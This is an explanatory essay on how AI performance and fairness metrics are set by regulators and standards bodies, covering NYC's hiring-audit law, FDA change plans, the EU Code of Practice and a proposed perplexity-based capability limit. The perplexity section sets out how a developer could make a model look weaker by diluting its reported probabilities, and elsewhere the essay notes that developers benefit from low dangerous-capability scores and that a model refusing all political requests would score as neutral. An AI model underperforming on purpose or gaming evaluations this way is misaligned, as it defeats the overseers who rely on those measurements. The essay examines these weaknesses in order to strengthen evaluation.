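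European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration by the European Commission in her decision of November 25, 2026. According to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

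In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

Committee minutes would help anyone understand a choice of metrics. The public consultation shows which metrics are in a draft, but not which ones the committee rejected or why. If a draft on bias left out predictive parity, for example, an outsider could ask for its inclusion but couldn't answer the arguments that had persuaded the committee to omit it.

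### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is much more specific. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The required metric is a form of demographic parity:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

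In the earlier hiring example, the tool recommended 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B, so Group B's impact ratio is 0.4. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

The city's law also sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but an employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies with the city's law if it publishes the figure. The employer might still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

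A metric required by regulators may not fit the decision. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the company interviews only the top 100, and these are 90 men and 10 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.11. The published figure of 1.0 would be correct under the rules, but a woman couldn't use it to judge her chances of an interview.

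Another problem is that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people. The rail company could argue that its screeners make the decisions, even if they nearly always accept the ranking. The over-reliance test described earlier would be good evidence against that argument, but the law doesn't require it.

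Few employers seem to have published audits. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer can decide that its tool isn't covered, and outsiders can't see how it uses the tool.

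Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, perhaps because candidates rarely know that software has rejected them.

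No one appears to have shown that the law changed who gets hired. Researchers can't tell from the published ratios, because employers with poor results have the most reason to avoid publishing by arguing that the law doesn't apply to them. If every covered employer had to publish, researchers could at least follow the ratios from year to year.

Critics of the AI Act dislike letting companies choose their own metrics, while defenders reply that uses vary too much for lawmakers to choose. New York's experience gives some support to both. The city chose the impact ratio for a single use, and that metric can still miss a large gap in interviews. But because the metric is the same for every employer, a journalist can compare employers without asking permission. A reasonable compromise would be to require one or two common metrics for each use, then let companies add others and explain them. For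 hiring, one of the required metrics should be the selection rate at the cut-off the employer actually uses.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

NIST can't require a company to use any metric, and it calls its risk management framework for generative AI voluntary. But a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a legal reason to follow it. They have a defence if they discover a violation through their own review and substantially comply with the framework.

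NIST has also begun to write "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comments and passes to private standards bodies. The topics include testing and the documentation of models and datasets. People outside the standards committees can comment before anyone has settled on a structure, when a missing metric is easiest to add. The standards bodies can still change the text.

Government buyers can be more demanding. In the December 2025 memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to write "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models. Agencies must also get basic documentation from vendors and a way for users to report bad outputs.

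The memo doesn't specify a metric for either property, so an agency has to define its own. Suppose it measures neutrality by sending a model mirrored requests, such as one for arguments in favor of a tax and one for arguments against it, and counting refusals. A model that refuses 4% of requests from one side and 12% from the other has a gap of eight percentage points, but a model that refuses every political request has no gap and would win a contract awarded on this measure alone. The agency should also measure how often the model gives a useful answer, and have people with different political views grade the answers.

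In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps family doctors decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion. In the main study it flagged about 96% of the 224 skin cancers but correctly cleared only about 21% of the harmless lesions, so its overall accuracy was poor. The FDA accepted this trade-off for a device that assists a doctor who already suspects cancer. It also required further testing, after authorisation, in groups that had few melanomas in the original studies.

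The FDA also has a procedure for AI that changes after approval. Its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in its application, along with the tests and acceptance criteria for each. If a later version meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The manufacturer proposes the criteria, as under the AI Act, but the FDA has to agree to them in advance.

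If such a plan allows any update whose recall is no more than two percentage points below the current version's, five updates could reduce recall from 96% to 86% without breaking the rule. A safer plan would compare every update with the version that the FDA originally authorised. It should also require new test cases periodically.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks of evaluations

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single use, so setting a metric in advance is even harder. According to the European Parliament, the European Commission hadn't requested harmonised standards for these models as of October 2026. The Commission instead points companies to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but signing doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

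The Code's chapter on safety covers the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Signatories agree to evaluate these models rigorously, which the Code breaks down into three qualities:

| Quality | What it means | What could spoil it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal validity | The result is sound for the test the evaluators ran | Leaked answers, faulty grading, too few tasks |
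| External validity | The result holds outside the test | A test setting unlike real use |
| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Missing settings, changes to the model |

Achieving all three at once can be hard. Publishing the test items helps others reproduce a result but risks contamination, and field trials are hard to repeat. A company can avoid publishing the items by giving them privately to an outside evaluator who repeats the test.

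Signatories must also try to draw out a model's full abilities, because a dangerous ability can go unnoticed if evaluators give the model poor instructions or no tools. Developers benefit from a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, whereas in most of the tests described so far, they want a high score and buyers worry that it is inflated.

The Code lets each company set its own thresholds for acceptable risk. A signatory defines its risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached, and must explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code gives more detail than Article 15 on what makes a test sound, but two companies could still set different thresholds.

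### The dispute over perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

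Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The evaluator gives the model a passage and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). For *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

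Perplexity is a useful metric because it requires no answer key, takes little compute and changes smoothly as models improve, unlike the all-or-nothing scores discussed earlier. Du and colleagues' work on emergent abilities also suggests that models with similar training loss, which is closely related to perplexity, tend to have similar abilities on many tasks.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

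That last objection is important because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two models could both have a perplexity of 4 even though only one can work on its own for a day. If the limit applied only to perplexity, developers could keep improving models in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

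Perplexity would also be easy to game. A developer could make a model look much weaker, without reducing its ability, by reporting probabilities that are an even mixture of its real predictions and random guessing among 100,000 tokens. Each probability would fall by about half, so a perplexity of 4 would rise to almost 8. But the most likely next token would stay the same, so a program that always picks it would behave exactly as before.

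Even honest developers could report perplexity figures that aren't comparable. Two models can give a passage the same probability but have different perplexities because they split it into different numbers of tokens. If one model uses 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, a model that uses 500 has a perplexity of 16. Evaluators can fix this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token. They would also have to agree on the text and keep it private to avoid contamination.

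Perplexity would be more useful as one of several measures. A limit could also include tests of long tasks, with outside evaluators trying to get the best performance they can. Those tests are slower and harder to standardise, but they come closer to measuring the abilities that the limits are meant to control. OpenAI's proposal would also need a rule for cases where the measures disagree. A cautious rule would require the safeguards as soon as any one measure passes its limit.

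### Measuring whether standards work

In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report that NIST commissioned, Lane (2026) writes that there is no agreed way yet to find out whether AI standards achieve their aims. Lane cites earlier NIST findings that few projects of the main international AI standards committee had focused on measurement, and none had dealt with monitoring the effects of AI systems on society once they are in use.

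She proposes starting with a "theory of change", an account of how a standard is supposed to lead to its goals. For an accuracy standard, the account might begin with experts' time and meetings. The output is a published document. The outcomes might be that companies use better metrics and buyers reject unsuitable products, and the goal might be fewer missed cancers. Evaluators would try to measure each step before, during and after the standard's development. If companies adopted the standard but the number of missed cancers stayed the same, evaluators could look for the step that had failed.

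The main difficulty is working out what would have happened without the standard, because AI changes so quickly that products may improve anyway. Lane recommends using a comparison group when randomisation isn't possible. Suppose recall rises from 80% to 88% among companies that adopt a standard, and from 79% to 84% among similar companies that don't. The adopters improve by eight percentage points and the others by five, so the estimated effect of the standard is three points. That estimate could still be wrong if the adopters were already more careful and would have improved faster without the standard.

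Full evaluations can be expensive, especially randomised trials, though studies that use existing data can be cheap. As a rough guide to the cost, Lane mentions a US task force that recommended spending $5 million a year on an outside evaluation of a national AI research resource. This was a little over 1% of the resource's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years. She advises doing a feasibility study first and involving the people the standard affects, ideally from the beginning.

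Evaluators should also look for harm from a standard, since governments can use technical standards to keep foreign competitors out of a market. When companies don't adopt a standard, evaluators should ask why. If the companies haven't heard of it, better publicity may be enough. If they have read it and found it doesn't suit their products, the committee needs to rewrite it.
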